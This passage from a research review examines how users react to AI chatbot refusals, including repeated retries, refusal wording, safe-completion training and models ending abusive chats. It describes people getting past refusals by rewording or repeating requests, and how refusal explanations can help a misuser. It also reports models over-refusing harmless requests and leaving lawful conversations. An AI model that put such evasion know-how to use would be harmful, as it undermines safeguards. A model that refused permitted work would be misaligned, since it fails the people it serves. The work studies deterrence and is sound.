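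When the data contain a refused prompt and a very similar answered one, the same person probably sent both. In the three largest WildChat groups, between 77% and 84% of these matched pairs came from the same internet address, and at least 85% came from the same month.

We can't be sure these were the same people, because WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled version of their internet address. Several people may share an address, and one person may use several. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), another study of WildChat, treats results about individual users with caution for this reason. It also leaves out everything after August 2024, when there were huge spikes in activity, much of it apparently not real conversation. All of Kireyev's data on GPT-4.1 mini come from after that date, with an average of 20 risky prompts per address. The estimate of almost no effect for that model may therefore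 be a poor guide to how people respond to newer models.

Repeating a prompt is also not in itself a sign of misuse. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that more than a third of the English conversations in an earlier release of WildChat involved fiction. About 2% of the fiction users produced over 80% of those conversations, and some of them requested nearly the same story for weeks or months. One user revised the same time-travel romance in more than 30 conversations. These people weren't repeating requests to overcome refusals, and many probably just enjoyed reading another version.

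Based on counts from Gupta and colleagues, about 71% of the conversations that automated tools flagged as toxic were requests for stories, role-play or similar writing. Many people who retry after a refusal probably want a violent or sexual story, which may break a company's rules but is very different from fraud or hacking.

The people who leave after a refusal may include lawful users. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people who used chatbots for mental health support described feeling insulted or watched when a refusal misjudged what they wanted. If they left, a company would be wrong to count their departure as successful deterrence.

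Kireyev warns that both sites attracted enthusiasts and people testing the models, and that the figures shouldn't be applied to consumer products. WildChat required no login, which Gupta and colleagues suggest may have drawn people who wanted prohibited content. Users also had no account to lose, so these logs contain no evidence of how people would respond to a warning that another attempt could lead to suspension.

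### Ten tries

A persistent user cares less about one refusal than about the chance of getting an answer eventually. If each try has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a model refuses 90% of the time, someone willing to spend a few minutes on ten tries has a 65% chance of getting an answer. If it refuses 99% of the time, ten tries have about a 10% chance of success, roughly the same as a single try at the lower refusal rate, though a hundred tries would still have a 63% chance.

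The formula assumes that every try is equally likely to succeed, but an average success rate can hide large differences between requests. Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests overall. If every request has a 10% chance of being answered on each try, ten tries at a request will get at least one answer 65% of the time. But if the model always answers one request in ten and always refuses the other nine, repeating a refused request never works.

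Real models seem to fall between these extremes. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt 20 times per model with settings that varied how random the replies were. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts drew different kinds of response, such as a refusal on one run and partial help on another. Responses to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least consistent, and responses to requests about self-harm were the most consistent.

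Larsen's counts imply that 87% of prompt-model pairs never produced a full answer in 20 runs. For the other 13%, the median expected number of tries before a full answer was only two. Repeating a request would therefore usually fail on these models, but where it worked, it would often work quickly. The models were far smaller than today's leading systems, which may be either more or less consistent.

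Twenty refusals in a row also don't prove that a model will always refuse. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a prompt, there is still about a 12% chance that it will refuse 20 times in a row. A company needs about 300 consecutive refusals of the same prompt to be 95% confident that the chance of an answer is below 1%, and even then the result might not hold for a reworded version.

Consistency also matters, because one lapse by the model can outweigh several refusals in what users learn. The misuser from the first example sees a 10% chance of success and stops once it falls below 7%. Suppose they are as confident in the 10% estimate as they would be after ten past attempts, and revise it in the same way as the estimates of punishment discussed earlier. After five refusals it falls to 6.7%, and they stop. If they tried a sixth time and succeeded, it would rise to 12.5%, higher than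 it was at the start.

This calculation keeps the fear of punishment constant. If the person holds that belief just as firmly and nothing happens to them, they also learn from each refusal that trying is safe, and would stop only after 15 refusals. Someone who never feared punishment would stop after 40. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a warning without enforcement can lose much of its deterrent effect while the user is still finding out whether the model will comply.

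### How common persistence is

If stricter models discouraged harmful requests, such requests should become rarer as the models improve. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examined 2.2 million conversations from six collections, though only WildChat covered a long enough period to show a trend. In WildChat, the chatbots' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, which the researchers attribute to model updates. The users' messages remained about as toxic as before.

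This is weak evidence against a large deterrent effect, because individual users may have given up while newcomers took their place, leaving the total unchanged. The measure also detects offensive language rather than harmful intentions, so it would give a low score to a politely worded request for a phishing email and a high score to a gruesome horror story. Creo and colleagues count any conversation in which both sides produce toxic text as a successful attempt to get round the restrictions, whatever the user intended.

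In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed 906 adults in the United Kingdom who used chatbots at least weekly (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). Among the 834 whose answers to the question about refusals appear in the results, 42% said that a chatbot had refused them at least once. Of the 338 people who answered the next question, 231 (68%, or 28% of the 834) said they had tried to make a chatbot produce something it had at first refused. About half of the 231 had done so more than once.

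The survey asked whether people had ever tried, while the logs count retries after a single refusal. That may be why persistence looks far higher in the survey than in the logs, where perhaps one GPT-4 Turbo refusal in nine led to a retry in the same conversation. Someone with a one-in-five chance of retrying after each refusal has a 67% chance of retrying at least once in five refusals. The survey could also capture attempts in a new conversation or on another chatbot, which the re-engagement figures miss.

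Most of the repeated attempts reported in the survey were probably not serious misuse. People could give several reasons, and they cited entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and finding specific information about equally often. One person wanted help with a gory scene for a book they were writing. Another tried again because the chatbot had misread a harmless request.

These motives affect what a refusal can achieve. When someone wants information, each failed try takes effort and makes the next one look less worthwhile. People who enjoy the challenge like the effort, and may have more fun with a model that is harder to beat. Correcting the model's judgement would help people with harmless requests more than any change in the refusal's wording.

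## How refusals are phrased and how users rate them

Refusals from recent AI models usually give a moral reason and rarely include an apology. Li and colleagues collected the most detailed evidence on how refusals are worded. They used 200 harmful prompts, 132 from a standard safety test and 68 from real chats, which covered 14 kinds of harm, including violent crime, privacy violations and defamation.

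### What refusals contain

Li and colleagues describe each reply by whether the model did what the user asked, the reason for any refusal and the manner of the refusal. The 16 models fully answered 17% of the prompts, partly answered 4% and refused 77% in words. For another 2%, the company's safety filter blocked the reply, so the user got no message from the model. Refusals were most common for violent crimes, at about 95%, and least common for specialised advice, at 47%.

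| Reason given | Share of refusals | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics: the request is harmful, improper or illegal | 70% | "Promoting violence is unsafe and unethical." |
| None | 23% | "I can't help with that." |
| Policy: the model's rules forbid it | 6% | "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that." |
| Inability | 1% | "I do not have sufficient information to answer this question." |

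The reason given for a refusal also puts the blame on either the company's rules, if the model cites its guidelines, or the request, if it cites ethics.

Nine in ten refusals were explicit. Li and colleagues' figures for each model imply that about 62% of refusals called the request or its purpose wrong. An AI model did most of the coding, but it agreed with human coders on this point in 91% of a test sample. Of the refusals, 55% offered help with something else, and 39% supplied an alternative in the same reply, such as steps for securing one's own account instead of instructions for breaking into someone else's.

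These averages hide large differences between models. The table gives percentages of each model's refusals.

| Model | Ethical reason | Request called wrong | Apology | Other help offered | Alternative supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 4 | 94 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 73 | 55 | 40 | 52 | 66 |
| GPT-5.3 | 87 | 61 | 4 | 85 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92 | 82 | 1 | 71 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 | 91 | 4 | 13 | 67 |
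| Grok 4.20 | 77 | 78 | 25 | 56 | 33 |

GPT-4o, released in 2024, mostly refused without giving a reason, and 72% of those refusals were identical. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%.

The scheme has no category for statements that the company monitors users or may suspend or report them. The closest category is ethical reasons, which includes mentions of illegality, so Li and colleagues' figures don't distinguish appeals to conscience from reminders of legal risk. None of the 25 sample replies they print mentions monitoring or punishment, which suggests that such statements are rare, although many of the replies are shortened.

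### How people rate different styles

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiment on refusal styles. In it, 480 people in the United States each rated a chatbot's replies to eight questions, giving 3,840 ratings. Every question sounded neutral, and a short description supplied the motive. For example, when the question was how to make fire without matches, some participants read that they were preparing for a camping trip and others read that they might need to destroy evidence of a crime.

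The replies came in five styles:

- a flat refusal;
- a refusal with a reason;
- a refusal that redirected the person to related information;
- partial compliance, a deliberately vague reply that gave general information and never said it was holding anything back;
- a full answer.

Participants rated each reply on scales from 1 to 7. The averages below follow from the published regression results.

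| Style | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency | Willingness to keep using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 | 5.49 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 | 3.30 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 | 3.24 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 | 2.51 |

Compared with a full answer, a flat refusal lowered satisfaction by about 3.5 points, while partial compliance lowered it by only 1.4. People also found partial compliance at least as transparent as a refusal with a reason, even though it hid the fact that the chatbot was refusing. They presumably mistook the vague reply for an honest attempt to answer.

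Zheng and colleagues took three of their styles from an earlier study by Wester and colleagues, *"As an AI Language Model, I Cannot"* (2024). People in that study found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that informed or redirected them, but the study didn't vary the user's motive.

The assigned motive had little effect on the ratings overall. Adding up the effects in Zheng and colleagues' regression gives an average satisfaction with flat refusals of about 2.4 for people assigned a malicious motive and 1.7 for people assigned a harmless one. For partial compliance, both averages are about 4.1. These figures don't support the paper's claim that people with a malicious motive reacted worse to refusals than people with a harmless one. Only the combined effects are meaningful, because the motive and the decision to refuse together determine whether the refusal was justified,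 so a regression can't separate the effects of these three factors.

People also dislike refusals of their own requests. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors see two models' replies to their prompt and pick the better one or declare a tie. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Refusals that cited a technical limit won 16% of the time, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%, or 4% when the other model answered the prompt.

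Visitors were a little more forgiving when the request was clearly harmful. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time if OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt and 7% if it hadn't. About 70% of the ethical refusals were to unflagged prompts, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals also did better when they were longer and when they engaged with the prompt's topic. Pasch suggests that ethical refusals are unpopular partly because they make people feel judged or monitored. If so, an ethical refusal may make users think they are slightly more likely to be caught, even if it doesn't mention detection.

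### Satisfaction and persistence

None of these experiments shows whether a refusal deters misuse, because nobody observed what people did after a refusal. Zheng and colleagues used replies written in advance, and participants couldn't send another message. Pasch left out conversations with more than one exchange, partly because later messages might be attempts to get round the model's restrictions. A study of deterrence would need to include those attempts. Chatbot Arena users also had little reason to retry after one model refused, since the other model's reply was already on the screen.

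A refusal that people dislike may still make them stop. Arena visitors preferred longer refusals. In the chat logs discussed earlier, however, one model's short refusals seemed to discourage further messages more than its long ones, though the data were too imprecise to be sure. Partial compliance could get good ratings but fail to deter people, because someone who doesn't realise that the chatbot has refused will naturally ask a follow-up question.

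Zheng and colleagues asked people how likely they were to keep using the chatbot, which is the closest their study came to measuring behaviour. A low score from an honest customer is bad for the company, but one from a misuser could mean they would either give up or move to another chatbot. The question doesn't distinguish between the two.

The malicious users in Zheng and colleagues' study were also only playing a role, and the researchers couldn't check whether they stayed in it. Nobody lost anything when the chatbot refused. The higher satisfaction with flat refusals in the malicious roles suggests that some people were judging whether the chatbot had done the right thing. A real fraudster would be unlikely to feel better about a refusal because it was justified.

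The questions were also mild. One was "How do vaccines work?", which became malicious only because the participant was supposedly writing a speech against vaccines. A refusal to answer that would surprise almost anyone, so the ratings may apply more to unnecessary refusals than to refusals to help with a crime.

### Shame or defiance

Two theories make opposite predictions about moral language in refusals. If people mainly respond with reactance, they will persist more after a reply that calls their request wrong, because it gives them something to defy. Li and colleagues lean towards this view. They draw on the linguistic idea of "face", the self-image a person presents to others. People who turn down a request usually protect the other person's face by apologising, hedging or explaining first, but the AI models did little of this.

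A refusal can offend users even when it expresses concern. When a user asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and suggested seeing a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues argue that such replies treat the user as disturbed and may provoke them to contest the refusal.

Moral language in a refusal may deter misuse by removing excuses, at least for people who are basically law-abiding. A user who reads "Opening your partner's messages without permission may be a crime" will find it harder to believe that the act is harmless or that no rule forbids it. "I can't help with that" leaves those excuses intact, and the user could even mistake it for a technical fault.

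Each theory could be right about a different group of people. Suppose a chatbot refuses 500 people with a harmful aim and 500 with a fair request that it has misjudged. After a plain refusal, 20% of each group retry, for a total of 200 people. Now suppose that adding a moral sentence cuts retries to 14% in the first group, by removing their excuses, and raises them to 26% in the second, by annoying them. The total is still 200 (70 + 130). A company that counted only total retries would conclude that the wording made no difference, even though it deterred some misusers and provoked some innocent users to retry.

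A randomised experiment would therefore need to follow people into new conversations and measure what they wanted. It should also test statements about the law separately from judgements of the request. Li and colleagues code "illegal" and "inappropriate" in the same category, but a reader who accepts "illegal" as information could still resent "inappropriate" as a lecture.

The closest randomised evidence, the Austrian licence-fee trial, gives little support to either theory. The moral appeal neither shamed suspected evaders into paying nor visibly made them more defiant. Getting a letter about a television fee is very different from being refused a phishing email, but the result is a reason to doubt that moral language does much good on average.

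### Answering safely in part

AI companies have been changing what refusals contain, mainly to make their models more useful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. Under the older method, a model either answered or refused, depending on whether the request seemed harmful. In one example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full technical details for igniting fireworks when the request sounded like an engineering problem, but flatly refused a blunter request for the same information. A user who was refused could have got the answer by rewording the question.

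Safe completion trains the model to judge its own reply instead. The model learns to choose between a full answer, general guidance without the dangerous details, and a polite refusal with a brief reason and alternatives. In the later stage of training, each reply receives a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

A clearly dangerous answer has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A flat refusal is safe, but if its helpfulness is 0.1, its reward is only 0.1. A safe refusal that offers good alternatives might have a helpfulness of 0.6 and a reward of 0.6, so the training favours it over the flat refusal. The formula still allows some risk, because a reply with *h* = 0.9 and a minor safety violation (*s* = 0.7) would get 0.63, slightly more than the refusal with alternatives.

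Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. The safe-completion model's replies were safer when the user's intention was unclear and about equally safe when it was plainly malicious. Human reviewers found its reply more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time. Helpfulness also rose by more than one point out of four for malicious prompts, partly because the scale gave a flat refusal the lowest score and a refusal with suitable alternatives a much higher one. The reviewers were assessing other people's requests, so their preferences don't show how the people who made those requests would have behaved.

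Safe completion differs from the partial compliance in Zheng and colleagues' experiment because the response can openly state what is left out. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 declined to give detailed instructions or calculations, explained that they could enable harm, and referred licensed professionals to safety standards and manufacturers' data. Safe completion's likely advantage for deterrence is that rewording a request should achieve less, provided the model withholds the same details from every version.

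OpenAI reserved outright refusal for people who state a harmful aim. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give them even general information that it would give others. This is a sensible precaution, but it means people who conceal their purpose get more help than people who admit it.

Both approaches remain in use. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, lists categories of request that call for "refusal or safe completion" (OpenAI, 2025). In Li and colleagues' data, the share of refusals that included an alternative rose from 7% for GPT-4o to 66% for GPT-5, then fell to 39% for GPT-5.3, which more often just offered to help with something else. *ALTSTEER* (2026), by researchers outside OpenAI, presents a similar method that keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

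OpenAI's models have become stricter about the most dangerous requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with prohibited hacking, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can also refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, so two people who send the same words may now get different answers. This makes a flagged user less likely to succeed, but it raises the perceived risk of punishment only if that user realises why the model has become stricter.

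### What an explanation gives away

Explaining a refusal helps honest users most when the model has misunderstood them, because they can then correct the mistake, supply missing context or take up the alternative. If the model has understood them, they at least learn that the refusal isn't a technical fault and can look for qualified help. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, adding a reason to a refusal raised its transparency rating from 2.72 to 4.25, but satisfaction rose only from 2.07 to 2.84.

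A dishonest person can learn from the same explanation. If the reason given is the stated purpose, they know to leave the purpose out next time. If the reason is that the request was too detailed, they may ask for less at once. The rating studies didn't test whether explanations improve later attempts, but the decision rule shows why such an improvement could matter. The misuser in the earlier example stops once the chance of success falls below 7%. They would give up if a flat refusal left them expecting a 6% chance, but try again if an explanation suggested a new wording with an 8% chance.

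The risk depends on how specific the explanation is. "This could help someone get into another person's account" explains the refusal to an honest reader but reveals little about how the model recognised the problem. Naming the phrase that triggered the refusal reveals much more. The risk also depends on how the model makes its decisions. A hint about wording could help a misuser a great deal with a model like o3, which answered one version of the fireworks request and refused another. It would help much less with a model that withheld the same details from both.

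## Replies to abusive users of conversational agents

The studies of refusal styles didn't record what people did after a reply they disliked, but researchers have done so for a different kind of misconduct, insults and sexual remarks aimed at a chatbot. Li, Soylu and Manning (2021), in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, varied the replies of a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa devices and counted how often people offended again.

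### An experiment on Alexa

The chatbot was Stanford's entry in the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams test chatbots on Amazon's customers. Anyone who said "let's chat" to an Alexa device reached one of the competing bots at random. Between May and August 2020, the Stanford bot checked what users said against patterns built from 500 common offensive remarks. When it found a match, it picked one of eight ways of replying and kept to it for the rest of the conversation. The nearly equal group sizes suggest that this choice was random, though the paper doesn't state so outright.

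Several of the replies resemble styles of AI refusal. Avoidance is a polite flat refusal. Confrontation, like a moral refusal, tells the user the remark was inappropriate. The empathetic reply apologises for not being able to go along. Some replies also changed the subject or used a first name the user had given earlier.

Li, Soylu and Manning mainly measured the share of conversations in which the user made another offensive remark after the bot's first reply. They also counted the turns until that remark. An earlier report on the same bot, *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), gives repeat rates for the same eight replies, and the last column of the table lists those rates.

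| Reply | Sample wording | Conversations | Offended again | Turns until next offence | Offended again (2020 report) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | "I'd rather not talk about that." | 1,724 | 91.8% | 1.0 | 55.4% |
| Avoidance with name | "I'd rather not talk about that, Peter." | 867 | 93.8% | 1.0 | 39.1% |
| Avoidance and new topic | "So, who's your favorite musician?" | 1,759 | 46.6% | 7.3 | 58.3% |
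| Avoidance with name and new topic | Both of the above | 860 | 40.6% | 8.6 | 34.6% |
| Confrontation and new topic | "That is a very suggestive thing to say." | 1,859 | 47.1% | 6.8 | 56.7% |
| Empathy and new topic | "Sorry to disappoint." | 1,814 | 43.2% | 6.7 | 46.1% |
| Asking why | "Why did you say that?" | 1,755 | 95.2% | 1.1 | 52.0% |
| Asking why with name | "Why did you say that, Peter?" | 836 | 94.7% | 1.3 | 63.8% |

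In the 2021 paper, changing the subject roughly halved the repeat rate. Without a new topic, almost everyone who offended again did so in their next remark, and the few who didn't soon ended the conversation. The paper's main result is that the repeat rate fell from 92% with plain avoidance to 43% with empathy and a new topic. About 45 of those 49 percentage points came from the new topic and only 3 or 4 from the empathetic wording.

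The earlier report contradicts this result. In it, people offended again slightly more often after avoidance with a new topic than after avoidance alone, a difference well within the margin of error. Li, Soylu and Manning don't explain the discrepancy. Their experiment started only after clearly offensive remarks, while the earlier one used a general list of banned phrases to identify offences. It's hard to see how this could turn no benefit into a drop of 45 points, so the true effect of changing the subject is very uncertain.

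The two sets of results agree more about wording. Among replies that changed the subject, confrontation did about as well as polite avoidance in both sets, and empathy did better, by 12 points in the earlier report and 3 in the later one. The 3-point difference would fall just short of significance after correcting for the number of comparisons. If these results carry over to AI refusals, calling a request wrong would neither deter people nor provoke them much, and a sympathetic tone might help a little.

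Li, Soylu and Manning tested addressing users by name partly because anonymity seems to encourage bad behaviour. Using a name with a new topic lowered the repeat rate from 46.6% to 40.6%, but this comparison isn't fully random. Everyone who heard their name had volunteered it, unlike some people in the other groups, and people who introduce themselves to a chatbot may be politer anyway. The competition's rules also prevented the team from testing the message most relevant to deterrence, that users' conversations were not anonymous or private.

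The repeat rate counts only repeats within a single conversation. Someone who stopped talking and insulted Alexa again the next day didn't count as a repeat offender, and would probably have reached another team's bot. About one in six of the remarks flagged by the tool that counted repeat offences was harmless. That would inflate every repeat rate, though it probably wouldn't favour one reply over another.

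### Opinions and reported feelings

Most other research on replies to abuse measures opinions or feelings. In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (Cercas Curry and Rieser, 2019), 472 online workers rated how acceptable chatbots' replies to sexual harassment would be in a workplace. Polite refusals scored highest, averaging 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the user off averaged 0.42, and flirting and insulting the user back scored lowest at 0.34. After sexual demands, however, avoiding a direct answer scored slightly higher than a polite refusal.

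These raters judged other people's conversations. In the Alexa experiment, plain avoidance, which is close to a polite refusal, had a repeat rate of 92%. A reply can therefore seem appropriate to onlookers without stopping the abusive user.

Hyojin Chin and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect on abusive users. In lab experiments published in 2020, they had volunteers abuse agents that replied with avoidance, empathy or a counterattack. The volunteers reported less anger and more guilt after talking to the empathetic agent. Guilt might stop someone from abusing an agent again, but the researchers didn't test whether it did. Cercas Curry and Rieser object that participants in an earlier version of this work had been told to be abusive. People following such instructions have little reason to feel guilty and no habit of abuse to give up.

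### A longer conversation about toxic comments

One sentence from a chatbot may be too little to change anyone's behaviour. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whole conversations between AI chatbots and people who had posted toxic comments on Reddit. The researchers worked with the moderators of seven communities to invite 7,393 people whose comments the moderators had removed and an automated tool had rated as toxic. Of these, 893 agreed to take part. The researchers then randomly assigned 553 to a conversation with a chatbot and 340 to a control group with no conversation.

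The trial had two rounds. In the first, the bots asked people why they had written the removed comment. Some bots then explained why it was inappropriate, while others told stories about the harm such comments do or cited the community's rules. Many users found these bots condescending. In the second round, the researchers made the bots more casual and had them ask general questions, such as whether the person had ever behaved online in a way they weren't proud of.

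With the new approach, the share of conversations containing hostility fell from 29% to 11%, and the share in which users reflected on their behaviour rose from 12% to 34%. Part of this change may reflect differences in who took part. The second invitation no longer mentioned the removed comment, and 9% of people accepted it, compared with 20% for the first.

Later behaviour did not measurably change. Foote and colleagues compared people's comments in the four weeks before and after the removal, and found no significant difference between the chatbot and control groups in how toxic their comments were or how many they posted. Moderators also removed further comments about as often in both groups:

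| Outcome in the next four weeks | Effect of a conversation, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Another comment removed, first round | −2.4 | −13.2 to +8.4 |
| Another comment removed, second round | +0.2 | −8.0 to +8.5 |
| Account suspended, second round | −0.8 | −6.3 to +4.6 |

These intervals do not rule out a modest effect. Combining the two rounds gives a change of about −1 point in further removals, with an interval from roughly −7 to +6. More than half of the control group had another comment removed, so even with a 7-point fall, most of these repeat removals would still happen.

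Users who had reflective conversations didn't improve measurably more than the others. Foote and colleagues suggest that these users may have rarely offended and so had little to improve, since users with a more toxic history were more likely to be hostile to the bot. Some participants also knew they were being toxic and didn't mind, so they learned nothing new from having the harm explained.

The trial measured what a persuasive conversation adds after people have had some sign that a moderator or an algorithm noticed them. Every participant's comment had already disappeared, and in the first round the invitation told even the control group that an algorithm had flagged it. The trial therefore doesn't show the effect of first learning that one has been noticed. The result is still a strong reason to doubt that a sentence or two of moral explanation in a refusal would change what people do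 weeks later.

### Ending the conversation

A chatbot can also stop replying. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) presents this mainly as a precaution in case the models have welfare of their own. Claude may end a chat only when the user asks it to or, as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. It must not do so if someone may be at imminent risk. The feature covers insults and persistent harmful requests, such as requests for help with terrorism.

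The user can't send new messages in the ended conversation, but can start a new one immediately or edit an earlier message and continue from there. In the decision rule, ending the chat slightly increases the downside of another attempt, because trying again takes more effort. The misuser in the first example expects a gain of 10 and a downside of 7, so ending the chat would stop them only if starting again added more than 3 to the downside. Losing a long conversation might add that much for someone who had spent an hour gradually steering the model towards a harmful answer, but they could recover most of that work by editing an earlier message.

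Anthropic has since made the worst abuse a breach of its rules. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026), the new rule doesn't cover ordinary frustration, pushback or research on the models. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reports that ending the chat is the primary penalty and that the policy doesn't explicitly mention bans. Wojcik (2026), in *Calling Claude a clanker probably won't cost you your account*, points out that some headlines still warned that rude users could lose their accounts. Users who saw only those headlines may expect a harsher penalty than they are likely to get.

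Most models cannot end a conversation and can only say that they are leaving. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from July 2026 with a harmless request followed by four increasingly hostile messages about the same task. The table gives the percentage of final replies with each feature, out of 48 conversations per model. A reply could have more than one feature.

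| Model | Said it was leaving for good | Stepped back but left a way to return | Objected to the abuse | Worked on a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 25 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31 | 23 | 23 | 25 |
| Qwen3 Max | 27 | 35 | 38 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21 | 25 | 15 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65 | 65 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 88 | 98 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 6 | 75 | 79 |
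| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 29 | 75 | 92 |

Announcing an exit is a weak threat if the user can keep typing. In four conversations, a model replied to the fourth message that it was leaving, but the researchers' script sent the fifth anyway. The model repeated that it was leaving in only one of the four. A real user who saw this would learn that the announcement meant little, much as users learn that a refusal means little when a model complies with a reworded request. Anthropic's feature avoids this problem within a single conversation by blocking further messages in the app.

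Models that can end conversations may also do so at the wrong moments. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) estimates that they would leave 0.06% to 7% of real conversations, depending on the model and the method. Attempts to trick a model into answering tended to make it refuse less often but leave more often, so letting models leave might stop some attempts that get past a refusal. However, some models left conversations in which they wouldn't have refused, which could cut off people with lawful requests.

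None of this work shows what people do after a chatbot ends the conversation. Anthropic's announcement gives no figures on how many users open a new chat, repeat the request or stop, although the company could count at least the new chats and repeated requests from its own logs. Guey and colleagues used scripted insults, so they had no users to follow.

### How far insults resemble dangerous requests

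Among the replies to abuse that changed the subject, the choice between avoidance, confrontation and empathy changed the repeat rate by only 4 points in the larger experiment. This small difference is surprising because wording should matter more for insults than for dangerous requests. An insult succeeds as soon as the user says it, so the chatbot's reply can only make another insult less appealing. A request for a phishing email succeeds only if the model writes the email, so whether the model complies matters more than how it words a refusal.

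The motives differ too. Someone who insults a voice assistant often wants amusement or a reaction, and a question about music can amuse them in another way. Foote and colleagues noticed that people who tried to provoke their chatbots soon got bored because the bots stayed calm. A fraudster who wants a phishing email still needs one after the chatbot changes the subject to music. The nearest equivalent to a change of topic would be a lawful alternative that meets the same need, such as advice on recovering one's own account. This could satisfy someone who has lost their password but would be of little use to a thief.

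Abusive users and people seeking help with fraud may differ mainly in the share who act on impulse. Suppose a change of topic stops half of the people who act on impulse and nobody who has a plan. It would then cut repeat attempts by 45% among abusive users if 90% of them act on impulse, but by only 5% in the fraud group if 10% do. Nobody has measured these shares, but earlier research that Foote and colleagues cite found that over two-thirds of Reddit accounts posting extremely toxic comments do so only occasionally.

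Some AI misuse probably resembles the Alexa case. Many of the sexual remarks to Alexa were probably requests for a reply in kind, not insults, and people also ask chatbots for sexual or violent text out of boredom or curiosity. A sympathetic refusal that changes the subject is worth testing on these users first.

Changing the subject also has a drawback for deterrence, because it gives no sign that anyone minds or has noticed. Li, Soylu and Manning warn that users could come to believe their offences would also go unnoticed in the real world. The review *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) cautions that a low repeat rate alone doesn't make a reply good. A refusal could briefly state that the request is off limits before offering something else. The Alexa results suggest that this would do little to increase repeat offences, since users told that their remark was inappropriate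 offended again about as often as those who heard only a polite refusal.

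## Warnings on decoy websites: threats, harm and offers of help compared

The Stanford team couldn't warn Alexa users that they weren't anonymous. But researchers in Australia and Britain, usually led by the legal scholar Jeremy Prichard, have given a similar warning to people trying to reach a pornography site. They randomly assigned people to see warnings that threatened detection, described harm or offered help, and counted how many went ahead anyway.

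### How the decoy worked

The researchers wanted to observe people who didn't know anyone was watching, because volunteers might have hidden their interest out of embarrassment. They used a honeypot, a decoy that looks like a real target. Scanlan, Watters and colleagues (2022), in *Creating Honeypots to Prevent Online Child Exploitation*, explain the set-up. A marketing company built a working fitness website, and adverts on social media drew young Australian men to it. Among the site's ordinary adverts for food supplements was one for a pornography site that didn't exist. A visitor who clicked on it went through these steps:

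1. Software randomly assigned the visitor to a warning or to no warning.
2. The warning, if there was one, filled the screen until the visitor left or chose to continue.
3. Visitors who continued, and those who got no warning, reached the front page of the fake site, with buttons to enter or exit.
4. Anyone who clicked "enter" got an error message about maintenance.

The researchers counted clicks on "enter". To make the decoy convincing, they spread it over several servers and attributed the warnings to an invented web-filtering company, which they gave its own web page. In the first experiment, 31,162 people clicked through to the fitness site from social media, and 419 clicked on the fake advert.

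The researchers did not ask visitors for consent, because asking would have revealed the experiment. The University of Tasmania's ethics committee approved the work because it served the public, carried a low risk of distress and protected the visitors' anonymity. The researchers recorded internet addresses but no names or ages. They aimed the adverts only at adults and showed ordinary photographs of adult models, not pornography.

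A site that claimed to offer child sexual abuse material would have raised serious legal and ethical problems. The decoy site in the first experiment therefore advertised "barely legal" pornography, a lawful genre in which adult actresses play characters who seem to be minors. Researchers have found that some offenders moved on from this genre to illegal material, so its audience may include people at risk of doing the same.

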